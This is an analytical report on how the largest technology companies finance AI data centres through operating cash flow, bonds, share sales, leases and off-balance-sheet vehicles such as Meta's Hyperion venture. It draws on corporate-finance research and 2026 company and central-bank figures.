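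The best-known test of whether a company's cash flow affects its investment uses the oil price, which fell by more than half in the first half of 1986. In *Cash Flow and Investment*, Lamont (1997) studied 26 companies with oil businesses that together owned 39 units in other industries. Cheaper oil reduced the companies' oil income but gave the other units no obvious reason to invest less. If those units cut investment anyway, the likely cause was the lost oil income.

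The 39 units cut their investment by an average of 1.46% of sales, and their investment also fell significantly compared with the median for their industries. The cuts were concentrated in units that the rest of the company had subsidised in 1985. Lamont concluded that less cash means less investment even when projects are just as profitable, and that different parts of a company share the same financial limits.

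Calvin Schnure, an economist at the Federal Reserve, disputed that a shortage of cash had forced the cuts. If it had, each company's cash flow should have fallen by more than its total investment. *Internal Capital Markets and Investment* (Schnure, 1997) found this pattern at only 12 of the 26 companies. Cash flow rose at six, including the chemical company DuPont, where it increased by $818 million while capital spending fell by $309 million. Seven companies cut investment by more than their cash flow fell, and one increased investment.

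The companies were hardly short of money either. Their combined cash and securities grew from $25.0 billion to $31.5 billion during 1986. Fourteen bought back shares that year, and twelve sold bonds to the public. Schnure judged that only Fina and Zapata were really short of cash, and both had probably been short in 1985 as well. Fina's chemical unit cut its investment by 0.95% of sales, the median for all 39 units and less than the average cut.

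Schnure's figures are strong evidence that most of these companies could have paid for more investment. They do not explain why units outside the oil industry cut back more than their competitors did. Cheap oil made new wells less attractive, which could explain a fall in total spending, but it gave a chemical plant or a railway no reason to cut more than the rest of its industry. Head offices may have told every unit to save when the largest had a bad year, whether or not the company needed the money.

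*An Analysis of Divisional Investment Policies* (Shin and Stulz, 1996) found similar behaviour in a much larger sample of about 3,000 diversified American companies between 1980 and 1992. In companies with five or more divisions, the smallest division's investment depended on the cash flow of the other divisions, while its own cash flow had no clear effect. Shin and Stulz found no sign that companies gave more to small divisions in promising industries. Companies seemed to set budgets by habit, giving each division a fairly stable share of the money available.

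The link was weaker at companies with little debt or highly valued opportunities, which describes the hyperscalers for most of their history. AI is also not a small division of these companies, so Shin and Stulz's results are at best a rough guide to their AI spending. But a loss in one part of a company can still reduce investment in another. Meta's legal settlement had nothing to do with demand for AI, yet Meta cannot spend that money on data centres. A fall in advertising revenue could also slow construction, and heavy losses on AI could leave an established business short of money even if it was doing well.

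*A q Theory of Internal Capital Markets* describes how a company short of cash may do best for its shareholders by favouring low-risk divisions over highly productive ones. A hyperscaler in that position might protect search or office software and cut spending on AI, even if it still expected AI to earn more.

### Outlasting a rival

A company with its own money can also use it against rivals that depend on lenders. Patrick Bolton and David Scharfstein explained why in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* (1990). Lenders cannot easily check how much a borrower earned, so a manager might hide profits to avoid repaying the loan. To discourage this, lenders threaten to stop lending if the borrower reports low profits. But the threat also gives a rich competitor a reason to push the borrower's profits down, for instance by cutting prices until the lenders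 stop lending.

Suppose a young company has an 80% chance of a good year, and will have to close after a bad one because its lenders will stop funding it. A rich rival can spend $1 billion on price cuts that reduce the chance of a good year to 50%, and it gains $5 billion if the young company closes. The price cuts make closure 30 percentage points more likely, which is worth $1.5 billion to the rival on average, or $500 million more than they cost.

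The lenders can protect the young company by being more patient. If they promised to keep funding it half the time after a bad year, the rival's price cuts would make closure only 15 percentage points more likely. That would be worth $750 million to the rival, less than the cuts would cost. But patience also makes it easier for a dishonest manager to hide profits, so lenders have to balance that risk against the risk of price cuts.

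A company that finances itself does not face this threat. It can lose money for years if its owners allow it, and rivals who know this may decide not to fight. An AI lab that needs new outside money every year or two is more exposed. However, its investors may be patient, and a hyperscaler may not want to ruin a lab that rents its data centres. Low prices and heavy investment are also common in ordinary competition, so they are not evidence that a company is trying to drive out its rivals.

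### Why dominant companies often invest less

A dominant company that can afford to expand may still have reason not to, because the extra supply could lower the price of everything it already sells. Suppose it sells 100 units at a profit of $10 each, or $1,000 in all. It could spend $60 on new capacity and sell 10 more units, but the profit on every unit would fall to $9.50. It would then earn $1,045, or $985 after paying for the capacity, which is $15 less than if it had not expanded.

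A newcomer has no existing sales to protect. It would earn $95 on the 10 units, or $35 after paying for the capacity, so it would build. The dominant company's profit would then fall to $950. If there is room for only one of them to expand, the dominant company would rather build first and keep $985, although it would not build if there were no risk of a rival doing so.

Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon found evidence of the same pattern in *Declining Competition and Investment in the U.S.* (2017). American companies had invested less since the early 2000s than their stock-market values would have led economists to expect, and they attributed part of the shortfall to declining competition. To test whether competition affected investment, they looked at manufacturers that faced new competition from China, a change that came from outside the American market. The leading companies in those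 industries responded by investing and innovating more.

The hyperscalers combine very large profits with record capital spending, although this evidence suggests that large profits from market power should go with low investment. The most likely explanation is that they dominate some markets but face a threat in another. Google's 2020 study of result quality suggested that it had little to fear from rivals in search. In AI, however, it competes with the other hyperscalers and with AI labs. People may take their questions to a rival's chatbot whether or not Google builds one, so holding back on investment would not preserve its old profits.

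The other companies also have existing businesses to defend. Microsoft's customers could come to prefer another company's AI assistant to the one in Office, and AWS's customers could move their AI work, and later the rest, to another cloud. Some of the spending serves cloud customers who are ready to pay now. But a company that fears losing an old business may also build a data centre whose own revenue would not justify it.

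The companies pay for AI data centres with profits from protected businesses such as search and office software, and they have reason to spend the money because they face competition in AI. If one company came to dominate AI, it would have less reason to keep building at this pace. If competition reduced the profits from search or office software, the companies would still have reason to build but less internal money to do it with.

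The companies can also spend more than their cash flow, as all but Microsoft did in the third quarter of 2026. Once a company has used up its spare savings, it must finance its next data centre at the cost of outside funding, even if it financed earlier ones more cheaply.

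## How much of the spending have profits covered?

Until 2025, operating cash flow exceeded capital expenditure at most of the hyperscalers. In the latest figures, it covers about 94% of that spending at Meta, 82% at Alphabet, 80% at Amazon and 57% at Oracle. Microsoft is the only one of the five that still reports positive free cash flow.

The table gives amounts in billions of dollars. Amazon publishes twelve-month totals every quarter, and its figures for the two earlier years come from a 2024 company release. Alphabet's figures come from Rijo, Meta's from Xinhua, and Microsoft's and Oracle's from *Analysis-AI investment boom puts Big Tech’s free cash flow under pressure* (Murugaboopathy and Dogra, 2026). Some amounts are calculated from the others by addition or subtraction.

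| Company | Period | Operating cash flow | Capex | Capex as share of operating cash flow | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Year to September 2023 | 71.7 | 50.3 | 70% | 21.4 |
| Amazon | Year to September 2024 | 112.7 | 65.0 | 58% | 47.7 |
| Amazon | Year to September 2025 | 130.7 | 115.9 | 89% | 14.8 |
| Amazon | Year to September 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | 125% | −42.4 |
| Alphabet | Calendar year 2025 | 164.7 | 91.4 | 56% | 73.3 |
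| Alphabet | Year to September 2026 | 179.5 | 159.8 | 89% | 19.7 |
| Alphabet | Third quarter of 2026 | 42.3 | 51.4 | 121% | −9.1 |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2026 | 32.8 | 34.9 | 106% | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | Fourth quarter of 2025, counting finance leases | 35.8 | 37.5 | 105% | −1.7 |
| Oracle | Year to May 2026 | 32.0 | 55.7 | 174% | −23.7 |

### From surplus to shortfall

Aldasoro and colleagues found that the five companies entered the boom with little debt for their size, because their businesses brought in more cash than construction required. In the year to September 2024, Amazon's operating cash flow rose by 57%, and its capex equalled 58% of that cash flow. Over the next two years, its operating cash flow grew by 49%, but its capex more than tripled. Oracle's capex rose from 47% of operating cash flow in the year to May 2022 to 174% in the year to May 2026.

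The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) repeats a judgement from the previous December that AI-focused companies reached an "inflection point" in 2025, when the investment they needed exceeded what they could finance from internal cash flow.

The accounts of the largest companies do not show a shortfall that early. In 2025, Amazon had free cash flow of $11.2 billion and Alphabet had $73.3 billion. According to Murugaboopathy and Dogra, free cash flow at Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta also covered dividends and share buybacks in their latest full fiscal years. The Bank's judgement covers AI-focused companies in general, some of which had much less cash. Large companies also had reason to raise money before they needed it, because they planned to spend far more in 2026.

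For most of the largest companies, the shortfall came in 2026. Amazon (2026) reported free cash flow of $1.2 billion for the twelve months to March. *AI“资本局”* (董, 2026), an account of research by the investment bank Morgan Stanley, reports that Amazon's and Alphabet's free cash flow both turned negative in the second quarter. Meta's did the same in the third quarter, as Morgan Stanley had predicted. By September, Amazon's twelve-month figure was $43.6 billion lower than in March.

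### A quarter or a year?

Press reports disagree about when Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative. 凤凰网's *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (2026) reported that it first did so in the third quarter, while Rijo counted that quarter as the second negative one in a row. Over twelve months, Alphabet's free cash flow was still positive.

Alphabet's twelve-month figure is positive only because it includes the last quarter of 2025, when the company had about $24.5 billion left after capex. From January to September 2026, its capex was $132.0 billion and its operating cash flow was $127.1 billion. It plans to spend $195 billion to $205 billion over the whole year, which implies capex of $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter. To avoid a shortfall for 2026, it would need operating cash flow of $68 billion to $78 billion in that quarter, compared with $52.4 billion a year earlier. Its twelve-month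 figure will therefore very probably turn negative as well.

A twelve-month total suits Amazon because its shops take in a lot of cash during the holidays and pay many of their suppliers after the new year. However, the total reacts slowly when spending accelerates. A quarterly figure reacts at once, but it also picks up changes that may soon reverse.

In the third quarter, for example, Alphabet's working capital, which is mainly unsold stock and customers' unpaid bills minus what the company owes to others, absorbed $17.4 billion of cash. A year earlier, changes in working capital had added $3.8 billion. Without these changes in either year, operating cash flow would have risen by about a third, to $59.7 billion. Alphabet's businesses were therefore earning enough to cover the quarter's capex with $8.4 billion to spare, but not enough to cover the capex planned for the next quarter.

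Meta's figure depends partly on when it pays its $9.9 billion legal settlement. If Meta paid all of it by the end of September, its free cash flow without the settlement would have been about $7.8 billion. If it had paid nothing by then, the settlement did not contribute to the shortfall and will reduce cash flow later.

### Why Microsoft still has a surplus

The Irish Times' *Microsoft’s cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* (2026) described a widening financial divide among the biggest AI spenders, with Microsoft on the stronger side. Yet Microsoft's capex of $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 was 49% of its revenue, compared with 40% at Alphabet and 38% at Amazon.

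Microsoft's operating profit was about 50% of revenue that quarter, compared with 32% at Alphabet and 14% at Amazon. Its capital spending grew by 30% from a year earlier, compared with 114% at Alphabet. Microsoft also rents many of its data centres, which spreads their cost over the years of the lease.

The surplus may shrink. Microsoft expects to spend more than $50 billion in the final quarter of 2026 and about $170 billion in the whole year (陆, 2026, *微软最新财报出炉*). Its cash payments for property and equipment grew faster than its total capex, partly because it pays for some equipment after delivery and partly because it used fewer finance leases, according to the news agency 财联社 (2026, *微软，业绩全面超预期*). About three quarters of its capex now goes on short-lived assets, mainly processors, up from half a year earlier. Processors can start earning money soon after installation, but Microsoft will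 have to replace them long before the buildings.

A combined figure can hide a shortfall at individual companies. Fitzgerald counts $62 billion of free cash flow across the four largest hyperscalers in the year to September 2026. Amazon and Alphabet together were almost $23 billion short in that year, so Microsoft and Meta must have had a combined surplus of roughly $85 billion. Microsoft's surplus does not pay for Amazon's data centres, so Amazon must cover its own gap even if the group as a whole appears to finance itself.

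### What gave way

Companies first spent their annual surplus on data centres, then some of the money they had been returning to shareholders. Alphabet cut its share buybacks from more than $60 billion a year to zero, according to 董. But it plans to spend about $109 billion more on capex in 2026 than in 2025, so ending buybacks covers only a little over half of the increase.

Alphabet reduced its share count by 13% over the previous decade, but the count is now rising. In the third quarter of 2026 the company raised $41 billion from bonds and new shares, more than four times its free cash flow deficit, so it did not need to spend its savings to cover the deficit.

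Free cash flow also leaves out the cost of paying employees in shares, which becomes visible when buybacks end. Alphabet gave its employees $8.6 billion of pay in shares during the quarter. This reduces profit but uses no cash, so accountants add it back when they calculate operating cash flow. A company can buy back shares to offset the new ones it gives to staff. If Alphabet had spent $8.6 billion doing so, its shortfall would have been $17.7 billion, about twice the reported figure.

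Meta has kept its reserve, which Phillips reported as $82 billion in cash and securities. That would cover a shortfall as large as the third quarter's every quarter for more than nine years. The reserve would run out much sooner if capex kept growing faster than operating cash flow, and Meta has not said how much it will spend in 2027.

Companies have good reason not to empty their savings first. Unlike stopping buybacks, spending the cash reserve could force a company to borrow when bond investors are nervous in order to keep paying its builders and suppliers.

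### How accounting changes the answer

The companies do not all measure capex the same way. Amazon counts the property and equipment it buys, minus what it receives from incentives and from selling property and equipment. Meta counts its purchases plus the repayments it makes on finance leases. Microsoft's headline figure includes the assets it acquires under finance leases.

A finance lease is like buying something on credit. The company uses a building or machine for most of its useful life, and records both the asset and the debt. An operating lease is more like ordinary rent, and companies leave it out of capex.

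Whether Microsoft's operating cash flow covered its capex in the last quarter of 2025 may depend on whether finance leases are counted. Murugaboopathy and Dogra report operating cash flow of $35.8 billion and capex, including finance leases, of $37.5 billion, a shortfall of $1.7 billion. If, for illustration, $7 billion of that capex was finance leases, excluding them would reduce capex to $30.5 billion and make free cash flow positive, at $5.3 billion. Both measures are valid, but the first treats a newly leased building as something Microsoft has bought, while the second counts only what it paid for property and equipment that quarter.

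Leases can also drop out of the first measure when a company assumes that its buildings will last longer. Microsoft raised the assumed life of its data centres from 15 years to 25 in the quarter to June 2026, according to 董. Under American rules, a lease is normally a finance lease if it covers the major part of an asset's remaining life, which many companies take to mean at least 75%. A 15-year lease on a new building covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year life, so the longer assumption can turn it into an operating lease.

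If half of the $7 billion in the example moved this way, capex would fall to $34.0 billion and the $1.7 billion shortfall would become a $1.8 billion surplus. Microsoft would still occupy the same buildings and pay the same rent. The longer life may well be realistic, since the shell of a data centre can outlast several generations of chips. But comparing Microsoft's capex before and after the change will understate how fast its commitments have grown.

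Rent on an operating lease reduces operating cash flow in each year of the lease, so the cost lowers free cash flow over the course of the lease instead of at the start. Repayments on a finance lease are recorded as repayments of debt, so a measure of free cash flow that subtracts only purchases excludes them.

At Oracle, the main question is whether customer prepayments count as cash from the business. Oracle received $4.6 billion from customers in advance to help pay for capex, 董 reports. It lists the money as deferred revenue, meaning payment for services it has yet to provide, and such payments normally raise operating cash flow. But Morgan Stanley considers these prepayments closer to borrowing, because Oracle will hold the money for more than a year before it counts as revenue and must record interest on it in the meantime. At 6.9%, the yield on Oracle's ten-year bonds, the interest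 would be about $320 million a year. Without the prepayments, Oracle's operating cash flow in the year to May 2026 would have been $27.4 billion, and its free cash flow would have been −$28.3 billion instead of −$23.7 billion.

Two other measures can mislead. The Bank of England charts "unlevered" free cash flow, which leaves out interest payments and so overstates the cash a company has left, especially as its debts grow. Murugaboopathy and Dogra write that the five companies' capex will exceed their free cash flow by 2027, but this happens whenever capex takes more than half of a company's operating cash flow. Amazon's capex had already exceeded its free cash flow by September 2023, when it still had $21.4 billion of free cash flow.

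### Projections for 2027

Most forecasters expect the shortfall to grow. Murugaboopathy and Dogra used averages of analysts' forecasts from July 2026 for the four largest hyperscalers and Oracle. On those forecasts, the companies' combined annual operating cash flow would rise by about $340 billion between 2025 and 2027, while their capex would rise by $534 billion. Their combined free cash flow would therefore fall by $194 billion.

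Morgan Stanley's September research was more pessimistic, forecasting capex of more than $1.2 trillion in 2027 and operating cash flow of about $1 trillion. Small errors in either forecast would change the gap between them a lot. If capex were 10% higher than $1.2 trillion, the gap would grow from $200 billion to $320 billion. If operating cash flow were 10% higher instead, the gap would shrink to $100 billion.

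Arete, a London research firm, projected that the four largest hyperscalers would spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their underlying businesses would generate (Saxena, 2026, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*). The spending forecast looks too low if it includes 2026. The four companies plan to spend at least $720 billion that year, which would leave less than $1.1 trillion for 2027 and 2028 combined. Morgan Stanley expects more than that in 2027 alone, although its figure also includes Oracle.

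The companies have given only partial guidance on future spending. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports that Amazon expects to spend "significantly" more in 2027 than this year's $220 billion. Alphabet expects its capex to exceed $300 billion, according to 凤凰网. Meta says only that it will keep investing aggressively.

Past forecasts of capex for a whole year have mostly been too low:

- Amazon planned to spend $200 billion in 2026 when the year began and raised the figure to $220 billion in July, D'Innocenzio reported.
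- Alphabet raised its plan for 2026 from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion in July, when analysts were expecting about $188 billion, according to S&P Global (2026).
- Analysts' combined forecast of 2026 capex for the five companies rose from about $485 billion in January to around $730 billion in July, an increase of half in six months.
- For 2028, the average forecast went from less than $600 billion in December 2025 to more than $1 trillion by the following July, as the Bank of England noted.

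Forecasts made close to the end of a year have been more accurate. CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* (2025) reported in October that Amazon expected to spend about $125 billion that year. Amazon spent $128 billion.

Unlike in earlier quarters, analysts overestimated capital spending in the latest one. They forecast $50.7 billion for Microsoft, which spent $45.2 billion, and $55.1 billion for Alphabet, which spent $51.4 billion. Alphabet did not lower its spending plan for the year, so it may spend the difference a few months later.

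Alphabet's free cash flow was −$9.1 billion, below the −$2.7 billion analysts had expected, even though its capex was lower than they had forecast. They had overestimated the cash coming in by about $10 billion, more than twice their error on capex. Forecasts for 2027 could be wrong in the same way, particularly if customers take longer to pay or chips stay longer in the warehouse.

### How far would spending have to fall?

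A company whose profits cannot cover all its plans can still pay for a great deal of construction. The next table shows how much each company would have had to cut capex to bring free cash flow back to zero. The last column shows how much operating cash flow would have had to rise instead, with capex unchanged.

| Company | Period | Cut in capex | Or rise in operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
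| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2026 | None | None |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2026 | 6% | 6% |
| Alphabet | Third quarter of 2026 | 18% | 21% |
| Amazon | Year to September 2026 | 20% | 25% |
| Oracle | Year to May 2026 | 43% | 74% |

After such a cut, Amazon would still have spent $168 billion, about 30% more than in 2025. Alphabet would have spent $42 billion in the quarter, 77% more than a year earlier. Both companies could therefore have kept expanding quickly with their own money, and they use outside money to expand faster.

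Oracle has much less choice about whether to use outside funding. Without it, the company would have had to cut its construction by more than two fifths, and even a year of very fast growth would not have closed the gap.

Amazon's operating cash flow grew by 29% in the latest year. If it grew as fast again, it would reach about $217 billion, almost enough to cover another year of capex at the $220 billion planned for this year. Amazon would then need outside money mainly for the further increase it has promised for 2027. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company can fund the plan. He is probably right if borrowing counts, but Amazon's profits alone are unlikely to be enough.

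Alphabet's plans exceed its own resources by a wider margin. Its operating cash flow grew by 13% in the first nine months of 2026. At that rate, it would rise from $179.5 billion in the latest twelve months to about $203 billion in the next twelve. If Alphabet spent $300 billion in 2027, it would be $97 billion short and would have to cut the plan by about a third to pay for it out of operating cash flow.

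These calculations leave no cash for dividends or buybacks, and they assume that a company can cut capex without losing revenue. Cloud companies can sell only the computing power they have installed, so a large cut now would reduce their growth in a year or two. They have also signed chip and building contracts that they cannot easily cancel. Returning to self-financing would be much easier for a company that could slow future orders and let its operating cash flow catch up than for one that had to stop work already under way.

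## What do the hyperscalers use when profits are not enough?

A company that wants to build more than its cash flow allows can borrow money, sell new shares, or rent a data centre that someone else builds. The hyperscalers did all three in 2026. Bonds and new shares appear in a company's accounts as soon as it sells them, but most of the rent it has promised for unfinished buildings does not, so published debt understates how much these companies have agreed to pay.

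### Bonds

Bonds have been the hyperscalers' main source of outside money, with sales of more than $100 billion in 2025, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). A bond is a loan that a company sells to investors in small pieces, usually with fixed interest and a fixed repayment date. Most of the hyperscalers' bonds run for more than five years, so the companies will not have to replace them while still building data centres.

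The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds sold by companies with investment-grade ratings, which rating agencies give to borrowers they think unlikely to default. Morgan Stanley put the hyperscalers' share at 19% for roughly the first eight months of the year, 董 reports, but it excluded bonds sold by banks and other financial companies from the total.

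Broader counts of AI-related debt are about twice as high as the Bank's figure. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) also cites a Federal Reserve measure of more than $680 billion, which includes some but not all private bond sales.

The hyperscalers don't spend all the money they borrow on data centres. The four largest still had positive combined free cash flow in the year to September 2026, so they borrowed far more than their combined capex required. Alphabet (2026) says its bonds are for general corporate purposes, and in March it bought the security company Wiz for $29.5 billion.

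Alphabet borrowed $51.8 billion in the first half of 2026, in six currencies. Its dollar bonds pay average interest of 4.80% and run for an average of 15 years, while some of its sterling bonds mature in 2126. Its long-term debt rose from $49 billion to $101 billion in six months. Rijo reports that Alphabet issued another $28.7 billion of bonds in the third quarter.

So far Alphabet can easily afford this debt. In the second quarter it incurred about $1.6 billion in interest, including some that it added to the cost of unfinished buildings, and earned $1.4 billion in interest on its savings.

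### Alphabet's share sale

On 1 June 2026 Alphabet announced plans to raise up to $80 billion by selling shares, according to Axios' *Alphabet seeks $80 billion to fund AI buildout* (2026). The total included $10 billion from the investment group Berkshire Hathaway. Within days the plan had grown to $90 billion, according to *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026) by Cleary Gottlieb, Alphabet's lawyers. But Alphabet received only $49.5 billion in June, after fees, according to its filing.

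| Part of the sale ($bn) | Announced | Final size | Received by 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public offerings | 30 | 40.0 | 39.5 |
| Berkshire Hathaway | 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Shares to sell gradually | 40 | 40.0 | 0 |
| Total | 80 | 90.0 | 49.5 |

Alphabet sold another $12.4 billion of shares between July and September, bringing the total to about $62 billion. It intends to use the gradual sales mainly to pay the tax due when employees receive shares. Those sales do not pay for data centres directly, but without them Alphabet would need other cash for the tax.

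Alphabet raised about $19 billion of the June money by selling mandatory convertible preferred shares. These pay 6.25% a year until May 2029 and then turn into ordinary shares. Each $1,000 invested will become between 2.252 and 2.816 Class A shares, depending on the price. If the shares trade at $400, the holder gets 2.5 shares, worth $1,000. At $300 the holder gets the maximum number, worth $845, and at $500 the minimum, worth $1,126. Alphabet never has to repay the $1,000, so these investors bear the loss if its AI investments disappoint and its shares fall.

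Alphabet sold shares while it could still borrow cheaply, although companies usually borrow first. It probably did so because selling shares leaves more room to borrow later, and because the sale diluted existing shareholders very little. The 86 million ordinary shares it sold in June increased the total number of shares by only about 0.7%.

### Leases and orders

A company that rents a data centre normally records the lease as a liability when it gets the use of the building. If it signs the lease before the data centre is built, the promised rent at first appears only in the notes to its accounts. This is an off-balance-sheet commitment, which is binding but not recorded as debt.

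In September 2026, Morgan Stanley counted leases that had not yet begun worth $329 billion at Microsoft, $279 billion at Meta, $261 billion at Oracle, $137 billion at Amazon and $85 billion at Alphabet. The total, almost $1.1 trillion, is growing quickly. *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note in Meta's accounts, puts the company's figure at $182.9 billion at the end of March. btw.media reported that Meta signed about $68 billion of further leases in July, after reaching $279 billion at the end of June. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that Alphabet's figure rose to $130.5 billion by the end of September.

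These totals add up many years of rent without discounting future payments. A lease at $1 billion a year for 20 years counts as $20 billion, but a company that could earn 6% on its money would need only about $11.5 billion today to make all the payments. Future rent of $20 billion is therefore not equivalent to $20 billion of bonds.

Purchase commitments are larger still. At the end of June, Alphabet had committed to buy $707.0 billion of goods and services. By the end of September the total was $924.4 billion, an increase of more than its planned capex for the whole of 2026. Most of the June total was for long-term agreements that reserve factory capacity and components for its data centres and for the chip systems it sells. The June total also included energy contracts, which generally require Alphabet to pay for a minimum amount of power even if it uses less.

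An order of this kind differs from a debt because the buyer gets something for its money. Much of the $924.4 billion will appear as capex over the next few years, so adding it to capex forecasts would count that spending twice. Alphabet's customers have also signed contracts for $567.7 billion of revenue that it has not yet earned. However, Alphabet must pay its suppliers even if some of those customers fail to pay. Of the expected revenue, $16.8 billion comes from Crux AI, a joint venture that Google partly owns.

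Alphabet has also given $98.5 billion of guarantees and backstops for other companies' data centres and power equipment. In a typical backstop, a developer rents a building to a tenant that lenders do not fully trust, and Alphabet promises to pay if the tenant does not. The developer can then borrow against that promise, and Alphabet spends nothing unless the tenant defaults.

### Who owns and pays for Hyperion

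Companies can combine a lease, a guarantee and a large loan in a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate legal entity that owns a data centre and borrows against it. The best-known example is Hyperion, a campus of about two gigawatts that Meta is building in Louisiana.

In October 2025 Meta (2025) announced that funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital would own 80% of a joint venture for the campus, and Meta would keep 20%. Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings. Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion, so Meta received cash from a project it had been spending on.

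Most of the money is borrowed. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) describes an investment of about $30 billion, of which $27 billion, or about 90%, came from bonds. The lenders, who include the bond manager PIMCO, receive 6.58% interest a year, and the last of the debt falls due in 2049.

Meta also puts the cost of developing the campus at $27 billion, which is a separate figure from the debt. Interest on the bonds is about $1.8 billion a year and Meta's leases do not start until 2029, so some of the borrowed money may be used to pay interest during construction.

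The $27 billion development budget covers the buildings and long-lived equipment for power, cooling and connections, but not the AI chips. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a campus a tenth of Hyperion's size needs about $2.6 billion for buildings and power and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. At that rate, Hyperion would need $26 billion for buildings and power, close to Meta's figure, and another $56 billion for computing equipment. Even with an SPV, Meta would still have to find about two thirds of the money for a working AI data centre from its profits or from other outside finance.

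### When Meta may leave

Meta will rent the whole campus on a four-year lease that it can extend four times, to 2049. At each renewal, it can instead give up all or part of the site. But the lenders need 20 years of rent, so a simple right to leave after four years would have made the loan very risky.

Meta therefore gave a residual value guarantee. If Meta gives up part of the campus, the venture offers that part for sale. If it sells for less than an agreed minimum, Meta pays the difference, up to a cap. The guarantee lasts for the first 16 years of operation, which covers every date on which Meta could leave before the final lease.

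Meta used almost the same structure for a $14 billion campus in El Paso, Texas, in which funds managed by BlackRock own 80% (Meta, 2026). BlackRock's side is borrowing $12.5 billion. The guaranteed value starts at about $13 billion and falls over time. If Meta leaves, it would have to pay at most the difference between that value and what the property is worth at that point.

Suppose Meta used these terms for a hypothetical campus that cost $10 billion. Lenders supplied $9 billion, an outside partner $800 million and Meta $200 million. Meta pays $1 billion a year in rent, most of which goes to the lenders. After eight years, the venture still owes $6 billion, and the guaranteed value has fallen to $6 billion. Meta no longer needs the campus and decides to leave.

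| Sale price ($bn) | Meta's payment | Lenders receive | Left for the owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

If the campus sells for $4 billion, Meta's guarantee requires it to pay the $2 billion the lenders would otherwise lose. The owners get nothing from the sale, so Meta also loses its stake. But it no longer has to pay the $12 billion of rent due over the remaining 12 years.

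A cap on Meta's payment would leave some of the risk with the lenders. If the cap were $1.5 billion and the sale raised $4 billion, the lenders would recover $5.5 billion and lose the remaining $500 million.

Meta is most likely to leave if it needs less computing power than it expected. Other possible tenants may need less at the same time, which would reduce the sale price. The guarantee would then cost Meta most when its own AI business was doing badly.

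### Why the debt stays off Meta's accounts

Under American accounting rules, a company must include an SPV's debts in its own accounts if it is the SPV's "primary beneficiary". This depends largely on whether the company directs the activities that matter most to the SPV's financial results. Meta concluded that it does not direct those activities at Hyperion during construction, and Alphabet gives the same reason for leaving similar entities out of its accounts.

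Keeping the venture's debt off Meta's accounts is a close judgement. Meta owns only a fifth of the venture, but it manages the construction, will manage the property and is the only tenant. Its auditor, EY, listed the treatment as a key audit matter in Meta's annual report, according to *Meta spun off a $27 billion data center project* (2026). Auditors use that label for especially difficult judgements, and it does not mean they found an error. Morgan Stanley warned that the conclusion could change if Meta became more likely to have to pay under its guarantee. The debt could then move onto Meta's accounts when investors were already worried.

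Meta also leaves the lease and the guarantee off its balance sheet for now. The lease has not begun, and companies generally record a guarantee like this one only once they expect to pay. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that this understates what Meta owes, because Meta is certain either to renew the lease or to pay under the guarantee. That is slightly too strong, because in the invented example Meta could leave without paying anything if the campus sold for $7 billion. Such a sale would require a buyer who thinks an eight-year-old data centre is still worth most of what it cost.

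Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that Meta could have borrowed the money itself at an interest rate at least one percentage point lower. On $27 billion, that would have saved $270 million in the first year and more than $5 billion over the life of the bonds. The venture passes the extra interest on to Meta through the rent.

Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta accepted the higher cost to protect its credit rating and its share price, since investors pay more for a fast-growing software company than for an owner of heavy infrastructure. Meta says it wanted speed and flexibility. The right to leave has value, as the example shows, and a company unsure how much computing power it will need in 2037 might reasonably pay for it. But the guarantee removes much of that flexibility, so Meta probably accepted part of the higher cost for the sake of appearances.

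### Shadow borrowing

In a March 2026 note, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing". The term covers obligations that work much like debt but mostly sit outside the company's balance sheet. A company that borrows to build a data centre pays interest and repays the loan. If an SPV borrows instead, the company still funds those payments through the rent it pays the SPV.

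A 20-year lease that the company cannot leave is very similar to a loan, whereas a four-year lease with no guarantee would be ordinary rent. The Hyperion lease falls between the two but is much closer to a loan. According to the BIS note, the companies may give several kinds of guarantee and may also commit to buying power or computing capacity for many years. An investor would have to read each contract to know how much of an SPV's debt is really the hyperscaler's.

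### What the $4 trillion counts

In its *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026, the Bank of England described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and estimated the hyperscalers' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) lists the companies as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX.

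The Bank of England's estimate of the hyperscalers' potential exposure adds existing debt to leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Morgan Stanley reached a similar total with a different list of companies. It counted $770 billion of debt and leases on the hyperscalers' balance sheets and more than $3.1 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments and guarantees, including those of the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom. In both estimates, debt on balance sheets is a small part of the total.

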